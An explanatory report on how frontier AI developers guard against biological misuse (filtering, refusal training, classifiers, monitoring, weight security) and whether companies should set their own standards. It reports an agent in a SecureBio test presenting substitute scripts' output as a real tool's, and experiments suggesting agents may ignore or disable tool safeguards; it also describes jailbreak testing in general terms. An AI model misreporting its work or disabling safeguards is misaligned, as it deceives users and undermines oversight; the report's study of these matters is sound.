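# Company-specific and industry-wide safeguards against biological misuse of frontier AI

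## How AI developers guard against biological misuse

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between May and August 2025, all four announced that their strongest models might be able to help extremists make biological weapons, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* on the blog AI Lab Watch. The companies had previously argued that their models were safe because the models lacked this ability, but they now argue that safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use, make the models safe. Each company decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards and which ones to apply.

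### Dual use, uplift and two kinds of AI system

Biology is dual-use, meaning that much of what a vaccine developer needs to know would also help someone who wants to spread a disease. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that a model that can reason over biological data, predict chemical reactions and guide laboratory work can speed up drug discovery, but could also help a person with little expertise recreate a known threat. Developers therefore have to sort requests about biology rather than refuse them all. OpenAI uses three categories: help with weaponisation, which has hardly any legitimate use; practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, which vaccine researchers also need; and general explanation. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models on biology, divides the 542 prompts of its BioTIER benchmark in much the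 same way (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). It would restrict the top tier, open the middle one to verified researchers and leave the rest open to everybody. The middle tier is the hardest to handle, because the harm depends on the user's intent, which the developer has to judge from little more than text.

The safeguards are meant to prevent uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources. A fact found in any textbook provides no uplift, so Anthropic does not aim to block single pieces of common knowledge. Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic compared its 2025 models with the tools available in 2023; a baseline that included last year's chatbots would make each new model look nearly harmless. Experts consulted by Anthropic thought most of the danger lay in help over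 long periods and many exchanges, and OpenAI likewise assumes weeks or months of persistent use in its analysis. Such prolonged use gives defenders many chances to notice misuse, and several of the safeguards below depend on this.

The systems in question are general-purpose chatbots and biological design tools. Chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude give advice, for example by explaining a method, finding relevant papers or suggesting why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on biological data, that produce designs such as protein structures or DNA sequences. One example is RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released in December 2025. It combines abilities that used to require several separate models, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets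 DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked.

Such tools are awkward to use, which has given some protection against misuse. The user must pick the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret the results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, warns that AI agents (chatbots that can run software by themselves over many steps) may take over that work. In July 2025, SecureBio's testers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT agent to use a design tool. It failed to install the tool, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. A year later, the brief cited a RAND Corporation evaluation in which agents managed the first steps of choosing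 and operating several biological tools. It also cited experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools will not be enough, since agents may ignore or disable them. The safeguards described next apply to general-purpose models.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers use several safeguards together because each one misses some attempts at misuse. They call this defence in depth, and it works to the extent that the safeguards fail for different reasons.

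In the earliest layer, developers filter the training data to remove documents such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. This is the only layer that tries to keep the model from gaining the dangerous ability in the first place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that removing dangerous material without damaging useful biological knowledge is hard, and that a model may infer the removed information from harmless material. The Forum's 2026 brief adds that later training or the help of other tools may partly restore what the filter removed. Some but not all of the Forum's members mention filtering in their policies.

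Developers next use refusal training, in which the finished model learns from examples of good answers, including refusals, and from human judgements of which answer is better. According to OpenAI's safety report *ChatGPT Agent*, the company trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. When biologists with doctorates wrote prompts meant to break those rules, the model answered safely 88% of the time, up from 78% for an earlier model, so skilled users can still sometimes get past refusal training. The training also changes the model's behaviour but not its knowledge, so anyone who can retrain the model can undo it. SecureBio found that the same model can also respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

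Because of those gaps, developers add classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its own. Staff defined which uses were forbidden, permissible but sensitive, or plainly fine, then generated artificial conversations of each type and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, and a universal one does so reliably across many questions. Someone planning a weapon would need a long series of answers, so a jailbreak that works only once is of little use to them.

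OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model to judge them, and it published error rates for both. On a deliberately difficult test set, the slower model caught 84% of the content that it should have blocked, and about a third of what it flagged was biology that it should have let through. The share of bad requests that would get past both this monitor and refusal training can't be reliably estimated by multiplying their miss rates (16% and 12%, which gives about 2%), because OpenAI measured them on different prompts and the layers may not fail independently. FAR.AI, an outside organisation that tests AI models and safeguards, spent 40 hours on the system and found three weaknesses, each of which defeated some layers but not all. It also thought that the system relied so heavily on monitoring that monitoring could become a single point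 of failure.

A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its biological classifiers had been off for contractors' exchanges over 11 months. Tests of the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed this gap.

Classifiers that err towards blocking will block some biologists' legitimate work. The usual remedy is trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users fewer restrictions. Anthropic can exempt organisations from some classifier actions after checking their legitimacy, security and record as customers, and it continues to monitor them. OpenAI's programme gives vetted customers detailed answers to dual-use questions but still blocks help with weapons. A later version, announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience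 with Rosalind Biodefense*, gives developers of biological defences access to the specialised model GPT-Rosalind. Trusted access makes strict classifiers tolerable for legitimate users but does not itself prevent misuse. Its weak point is the vetting, because applicants can pass with false credentials and their intentions are harder to check than their identity.

Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single exchange reveals. Because it runs after the conversation, it can be slower and more thorough than a live classifier, but it cannot stop the first dangerous answer. At OpenAI, automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats search for suspicious users, ban them, watch for their return under other accounts, and in extreme cases may notify the police. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company says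 this requires "near perfection", with people catching what the automated systems miss. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The physician Céline Gounder notes that there were five cases and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Activity that "could support" weapons development is far from a proven weapons programme. Monitoring is persistently difficult because suspicious activity often looks like ordinary research, which can itself look suspicious. Privacy rules also limit how much a company can keep and read.

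All these safeguards fail if someone steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief can run a copy without classifiers or account checks and train it not to refuse. In May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data are meant to make copying such a large file slow and easy to notice. The company aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not aim to stop governments that target it specifically or employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. An AI Lab Watch post calls the employee exclusion dubious because it probably covers many people, and an outsider who hacks one of them gains the same access. This objection to the scope of Anthropic's claim seems sound.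 The post also complains that OpenAI does not say which attackers it can withstand.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so securing them against theft serves no purpose. The downloaded model keeps the effects of training-data filtering and refusal training, but the developer's other safeguards do not apply to it.

### How a safety framework turns test results into safeguards

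A safety framework is a company's published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company's main promise is not to release a model that has reached a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, without stronger safeguards. Both companies have set two thresholds for biology. A model reaches the lower one, which OpenAI calls "High", when it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. It reaches the upper one when its help would let expert or well-resourced teams make novel weapons with far greater potential for harm.

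Nobody can test for the lower threshold directly, since that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. Companies instead use tests such as written examinations, planning exercises, computer-based laboratory tasks and long interviews in which specialists probe the model. For several of these, Anthropic set two cutoff scores in advance. A score below both counts as evidence that the model is safe enough for ordinary protections, a score above both counts as evidence that it is not, and a score between them calls for more testing and judgement. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the version of the company's policy in force in May 2025 required the stronger safeguards if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that it was far enough below it.

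### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

That clause determined which protections Claude Opus 4 received. Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). It had released every earlier model under ASL-2, which meant refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added the classifiers, wider monitoring and tighter security already described. After testing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company judged ASL-2 sufficient for it but expected a successor to come close to the lower threshold, so it began preparing ASL-3 before knowing whether it would be needed. Staff also wanted time to find faults in the new protections.

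The tests of Opus 4, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) sets out, pointed in different directions:

| Test | Opus 4 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial, plan for acquiring a weapon | 2.53 times the score of people with internet access only | up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk |
| Questions on biological weapons | better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
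| Two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72 | under 0.5 rules the danger out, over 0.8 rules it in |
| Interviews by biosecurity specialists | substantially more risk in some steps, critical errors in others | no fixed mark |

Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the knowledge questions but scored above the upper mark on one of the virology tasks. One internal team wrote up the findings, another criticised the report, and Anthropic consulted outside experts. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. They could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, so they released it under ASL-3 as a precaution, which they might withdraw if further testing proved reassuring. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower and stayed at ASL-2.

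In the best-known activation of biological safeguards, Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 even though the model had scored below the company's acceptable limit of 2.8 in the uplift trial. Anthropic judged the score too close to that limit to rule out the danger. Two executives weighed the mixed results and chose caution. They received outside advice but did not need any outsider's agreement.

OpenAI reached a similar point two months later, in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated the model as "High" while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold and that, because each new gain looked minor on its own, a company waiting for one decisive jump might never see it. An internal Safety Advisory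 Group recommended the classification and judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for its next flagship model, according to its *GPT-5*.

### Company policy, voluntary standard, binding rule

A safety framework is a company policy that the company writes, interprets and can rewrite. AI Lab Watch quotes clauses in the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI that allowed them to lower their safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer's comment about ChatGPT agent that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

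An industry-wide standard, which may be voluntary, would set a common minimum for all relevant developers and a shared way to measure whether they meet it. Developers can use similar safeguards without having such a standard. The Frontier Model Forum found refusal training and automated monitoring in every member's framework, but its taxonomy does not prescribe safeguards or identify the best combination. Two companies can both report that they use classifiers while one blocks far more than the other.

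A rule is binding when someone outside the company can enforce it with a penalty. A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework may still let them choose the thresholds and safeguards. Binding rules can also apply to companies other than AI developers. For example, a law could require DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are. This screening applies at the step where a design becomes physical material, whichever model helped with the design. In spring 2026, NTI considered a bill to make such screening mandatory the first serious bipartisan legislation of its kind.

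Should each frontier AI developer continue to decide for itself when a model could help someone make a biological weapon and which safeguards then apply, or should all developers meet a common standard? If there is a common standard, should it be voluntary, binding on developers, or binding on the companies that sell synthetic DNA?

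## The case for letting each company set its own safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework that took effect on 8 July 2026, makes the fullest written case for leaving safeguards to the companies. It argues that attacks and defences change faster than rules do, and that developers know their own systems best. It also argues that a company that holds itself to a very strict standard while its rivals do not may fall behind them without making the world any safer. Anthropic does not conclude that companies should keep deciding alone indefinitely, and its policy contains some of the best evidence against that conclusion.

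### Why developers want room to change their safeguards

Early versions of Anthropic's policy attached a list of required controls to each AI Safety Level. Anthropic now considers such a list "overly rigid" for models that do not exist yet. It prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue, for instance that a small team could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and to let the developer decide how to make that true. If a rule requires a particular kind of classifier and somebody finds a way around that classifier, a company could keep complying with the rule long after the classifier has stopped protecting anyone.

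Anthropic's first year under its own policy is a small example of how a company can correct its own rules. The policy required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026), in its public history of the policy, reports that it once finished a round three days late because staff were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. A regulator enforcing the same text would have had to penalise Anthropic for improving its tests or ignore the missed deadline. The deadline had also pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so the company extended it to six months. Another rule called for a sixfold margin of further scaling between a tested model and a dangerous one, which the company's methods could not measure with any confidence. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company relaxed a rule because it was harmful or because it was expensive.

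Fixed triggers for safeguards are especially awkward in biology. Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that they pose little risk, but the results do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. A law that required safeguards at a given test score would face the same ambiguity. A company can act before the evidence is conclusive, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, although a well-written rule could require the same caution.

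Defences also need frequent repair. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that the company built to search for jailbreaks of its own biological classifiers. Staff compared it with the bug bounties (competitions that pay outsiders to find weaknesses) that the company ran between April and September 2026, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the competitions took weeks or months. Anthropic evaluated its own system and has promised to publish a detailed account later. If the result holds, a classifier that passes an inspection in spring may need retraining by summer, and few rule-makers work that fast. But attackers can automate too, which is as good a reason for frequent outside testing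 as for company discretion.

Developers also know things that outsiders don't, because they see how people use their models. Anthropic's 2024 plans include retraining classifiers on what its monitoring finds, and changing the model's instructions temporarily when a full fix takes time. When the company disclosed the misuse cases CBS News covered in September 2026, it also said its latest models had stronger safeguards against biological research that could be used for weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). The company could strengthen those safeguards without waiting for anyone to amend a standard.

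However, access to the system does not guarantee knowledge of it. The 11-month gap in coverage of contractors' chats that Constantin reported came to light in a Risk Report, a public assessment that Anthropic's policy requires every three to six months. The policy also requires the company to report notable departures from the safeguards it has described. Self-reporting revealed this gap, but only after it had occurred.

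Publishing fewer details about safeguards can help prevent misuse. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out the company's goals for improvement, omits some details to avoid revealing too much to attackers about current protections. A very detailed public standard would risk revealing the same kind of information. A standard that stated the required result and left the methods to confidential inspection would mostly avoid this.

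Finally, good safeguards can spread without being compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that other companies can adopt a safety technique once it is published, and that responsible practices attract talented staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own first policy in September 2023, and that some companies later built biological classifiers like its own. Governments have also drawn on company frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for legislation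 in California, New York and the European Union.

This record shows that companies can try out measures that others later adopt and legislators write into law. It is weaker evidence that imitation alone will produce adequate safeguards. The companies were building similar models under similar public pressure, so some might have reached the same measures anyway. A rival may also copy the idea of a framework but make its own less strict. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He adds that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

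### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends for everyone

Anthropic's policy separates what the company intends to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". Two rows of its table concern chemical and biological weapons:

| | Lower threshold: known weapons | Upper threshold: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Replace scarce human experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
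| Anthropic's own plan | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, trusted access, continual attempts to find jailbreaks, and security controls | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, covering the likeliest routes to such a weapon; advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst of them |
| Recommendation for all developers | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights; this probably takes safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably and precautions against opportunistic theft | Make the same argument about all attackers; this probably takes safeguards that even well-resourced, well-staffed groups could not reliably defeat, and security roughly at RAND Security Level 4 |

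The policy's notes define the upper threshold more precisely. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the specialists whom the model replaces might number in the hundreds worldwide. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. A version from March 2025 referred instead to substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes, so the company has already changed once which danger the threshold is meant to cover.

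At the lower threshold, Anthropic's plan roughly matches the recommendation. The company expects to meet the recommendation continuously, though it doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting. Its security target is higher than the recommendation, because ASL-3 is meant to protect against organised criminals and corporate spies as well as opportunists.

In 2024, RAND published a scale for the protection of model weights, with five levels defined by the attackers a developer could withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. RAND described such an operation as about 100 skilled people working for a year with up to $10 million and a government's resources. Level 5 should stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

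Level 4 is meant to stop many of the targeted government operations that the 2025 version of ASL-3 did not cover. Anthropic could therefore keep every promise in its own column and still fall short of what it believes would keep the risk low. The shortfall is also greatest where a failure would do the most harm, since the other safeguards do not protect a stolen model. Anthropic writes that it expects to meet the industry recommendation for the lower threshold, but does not say this about the upper one.

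"At least as strong as" sets a minimum, and Anthropic may do better, but its work on security shows how uncertain that is. In May 2026 the company postponed a study of how it would work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet, to put the staff on other security improvements. It was then sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had not concentrated on the physical security in the original plan. A company free to set its own priorities can assign its staff where they reduce risk fastest, as Anthropic says it did, but outsiders cannot count on any particular protection being ready when a model crosses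 the threshold.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic explains the gap between the columns as a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but a company that restrains itself alone may achieve little. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The danger to society depends on all developers' models together, and each company controls only its own.
2. The strictest safeguards could take so much time and effort that a company would have to stop training or releasing models until it had them.
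3. If one company stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
4. The company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
5. The world could end up less safe than if that company had continued with good but incomplete safeguards.

Anthropic concludes that it should promise only what it can achieve regardless of what others do, and campaign for the rest through example, research and lobbying. It dropped its earlier commitment to pause development for this reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

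Much of this is persuasive. A promise a company will probably break is worth little, and staff have a motive to avoid an honest finding if they know it would halt the business. A demanding but reachable target may get more done. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which were part of a standard it could reach.

However, the argument depends on conditions that do not always hold. Anthropic writes that the situation in step 3 "has not yet arisen", though it thinks such a situation is likely enough to plan for. Step 4 assumes that the company does more good by being at the frontier than harm by advancing it. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports this assumption, but he has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the policy gives outsiders no way to check it.

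The argument also applies better to some safeguards than to others. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 on its own, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and went on competing. Competition therefore did not prevent a serious company from guarding against help with known weapons, and a rival with weaker protections cannot simply claim that stronger ones are unaffordable. The problem is more plausible at the upper threshold, but even there Anthropic's main illustration is RAND's view that Level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's biological recommendation is for roughly Level 4, and RAND's judgement about Level 5 does not establish that a developer cannot reach Level 4 alone.

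A larger difficulty is that a collective-action problem, though a good reason for one company not to bind itself unconditionally, is also the textbook reason for binding every company at once. If each developer would accept stricter safeguards provided its rivals did the same, a common rule meets that condition, which no developer can meet alone. If some rivals would instead use another company's pause to overtake it, only enforcement will restrain them. Neither case supports leaving the standard to each company. A defender of company-set safeguards can reply that a national rule would not reach developers abroad, so the problem would reappear between countries. That is a serious objection, and it is why Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their rules.

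Common governance could even make the safeguards cheaper. Anthropic bases the security needed at the upper threshold on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible regime enforcing its recommendations. As such a regime covers more of the powerful actors, each developer has fewer of them to defend against.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Between the unconditional plan and the recommendations, Anthropic has added three commitments that take effect only when competitors are in a certain position. They appear in Appendix A of the policy:

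| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
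| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

These commitments turn part of the Race to the Top into written policy, but they do little against biological weapons. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model by its ability to automate AI research, for example by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A model could cross the upper biological threshold without meeting that definition, in which case neither promise to delay would apply. The commitment to match a better safeguard would still apply, but it does not require Anthropic to delay or to spend substantially more than the competitor did.

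The conditions are also demanding, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are met. If several companies are close together at the frontier and only some are careful, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all safe. Yet this is the kind of race that the collective-action argument describes. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice with its executives.

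A separate provision does cover biology. Anthropic may decide that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and still go ahead with a release, partly on the ground that its own models add little to the existing danger. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report.

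OpenAI's version is more specific about lowering protections. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but it would still allow large reductions if that company's safeguards were very weak.

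Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is the broadest of the three. The company says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers apply them, and it recommends those safeguards to the industry as a whole. It also says that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it does not list conditions for that reservation.

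All three companies therefore judge whether their safeguards are adequate partly by what other developers do. Each clause is defensible on its own, because strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if a would-be attacker can already get the same help from an unprotected one. Together, however, the clauses mean that one careless developer could give several careful ones a reason to relax their safeguards, and each would decide for itself whether the reason was good enough. A company might also misjudge a competitor's safeguards if the most important ones are confidential.

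### How much the argument supports

The practical arguments strongly support letting companies choose their methods. A developer should be able to replace a classifier that no longer works, or adopt a better one, without asking a legislature. The arguments are much weaker support for letting a company decide how much risk is acceptable or whether its own safeguards are good enough. Knowing a system well helps with those judgements, but so does having no commercial interest in the outcome.

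Anthropic's preference for arguments over checklists increases the need for an outside judge. Almost anyone can verify whether a company has installed a listed control, but somebody has to decide whether a "strong argument" is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises a good argument but also gets to "decide what is a good argument."

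Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties". Those third parties would determine which developers have to submit risk analyses and which arguments are adequate. A developer could cover a broad class of models in one analysis, and smaller companies would avoid unnecessary burdens. Where countries do this through regulation, Anthropic wants them to agree on standards of evidence so that none attracts developers by requiring less. Until such regulation exists, auditors and standards organisations could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic would keep the flexibility it values, but outsiders would make the final judgment.

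The remaining case for company control is mostly about timing. Anthropic warns that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for external review of its Risk Reports, and it calls its own efforts an experiment. A regulator that set detailed rules now might choose the wrong ones, or leave the final judgement to people who aren't qualified to make it. This supports starting with broad duties while developing competent reviewers, but the argument weakens as reviewers gain experience. By November 2026, Amodei had decided that it was time for legislation, whose principles would include risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside the companies. He presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards such legislation.

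## The case against relying on in-house procedures and people

Critics of company-set safeguards object that the protection depends on tests that each company designs and interprets, on a few executives who may leave, and on policies that the company can rewrite. They can object to this without believing that the companies are careless. They think the public can infer little about a company's next decision from its good decisions in the past. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which is unusually open about its decisions. GovAI's analysis notes that no other frontier developer gives a structured explanation of why it went ahead with its models, so some of the faults below are visible only because Anthropic reported them.

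### Tests without a fixed pass mark

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, the company dropped that requirement and instead required staff to argue from all the available evidence that a model was far enough below a threshold. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that predefined tests might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In the current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

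Anthropic still sets marks for individual tests, but no single mark determines whether a model passes a threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 shows how much this leaves to the company's judgement. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 is for vetted users. On the two long virology tasks that Anthropic had also given Opus 4, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91. In 2025 the company had said that a score above 0.8 ruled the danger in, but in 2026 it called such a score "notable". It attributed the 0.77, slightly below two earlier models' scores, to shorter answers that skipped steps on the marking scheme. On virology questions that included images, the model scored 0.56 against an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model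 passes the lower threshold.

That uncertainty does little harm at the lower threshold, because Anthropic assumes that the model has crossed it and applies the ASL-3 protections. Deciding whether the model had crossed the upper threshold was harder. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders thought that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The exercise gave the strongest sign of any single test that the model could replace scarce experts.

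But when five teams used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers also found the model weak at producing original ideas and at recovering from its own mistakes. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

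Two teams succeeded at protecting a crop, while five attack plans were flawed, and Anthropic's policy has no formula for weighing the first result against the second. Another company with the same policy could have declared the threshold crossed on the same results, and neither company would have broken its rules.

The same difficulty arose in September 2026 with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic placed below the upper threshold "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with that conclusion on the public evidence but finds that it depends too heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the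 model's resources. They are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to check for other dangers.

Anthropic replies that fixed tests go out of date, which is a good reason to let the tests change. Requiring staff to argue that a model is safe, instead of waiting for a test to prove it dangerous, is also stricter on paper than a pass mark. But neither point justifies giving the company that built the model the final say on what the results mean. Outside specialists from the consultancy Deloitte probed Mythos 5, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on two of the tests, but Anthropic's staff drew the conclusion.

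### Who signs off

At Anthropic, internal experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or release that depends on it can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, unless it rests largely on a comparison with competitors' models.

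One person can make the final judgement on a new model released between Risk Reports. According to the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic's experts send their findings and the internal feedback to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how the model changes the existing assessment. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation and receives reports of possible breaches. Staff can send a report to someone else, and a report about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member.

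OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or their appointee decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies, so the decision depends less on one executive, but it is harder for outsiders to know who was responsible. None of the three frameworks requires anyone outside the company to agree.

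The people in these roles also change. OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses severe risks, including biological ones. In July 2024 the company moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to other research, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over his responsibilities. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, and by July 2025 Quiñonero Candela had moved to lead recruiting. The company advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

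Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, succeeding Sam McCandlish. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, resigned in February 2026. thezvi points out that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of that month's new policy, was not at Anthropic when it made its original commitments.

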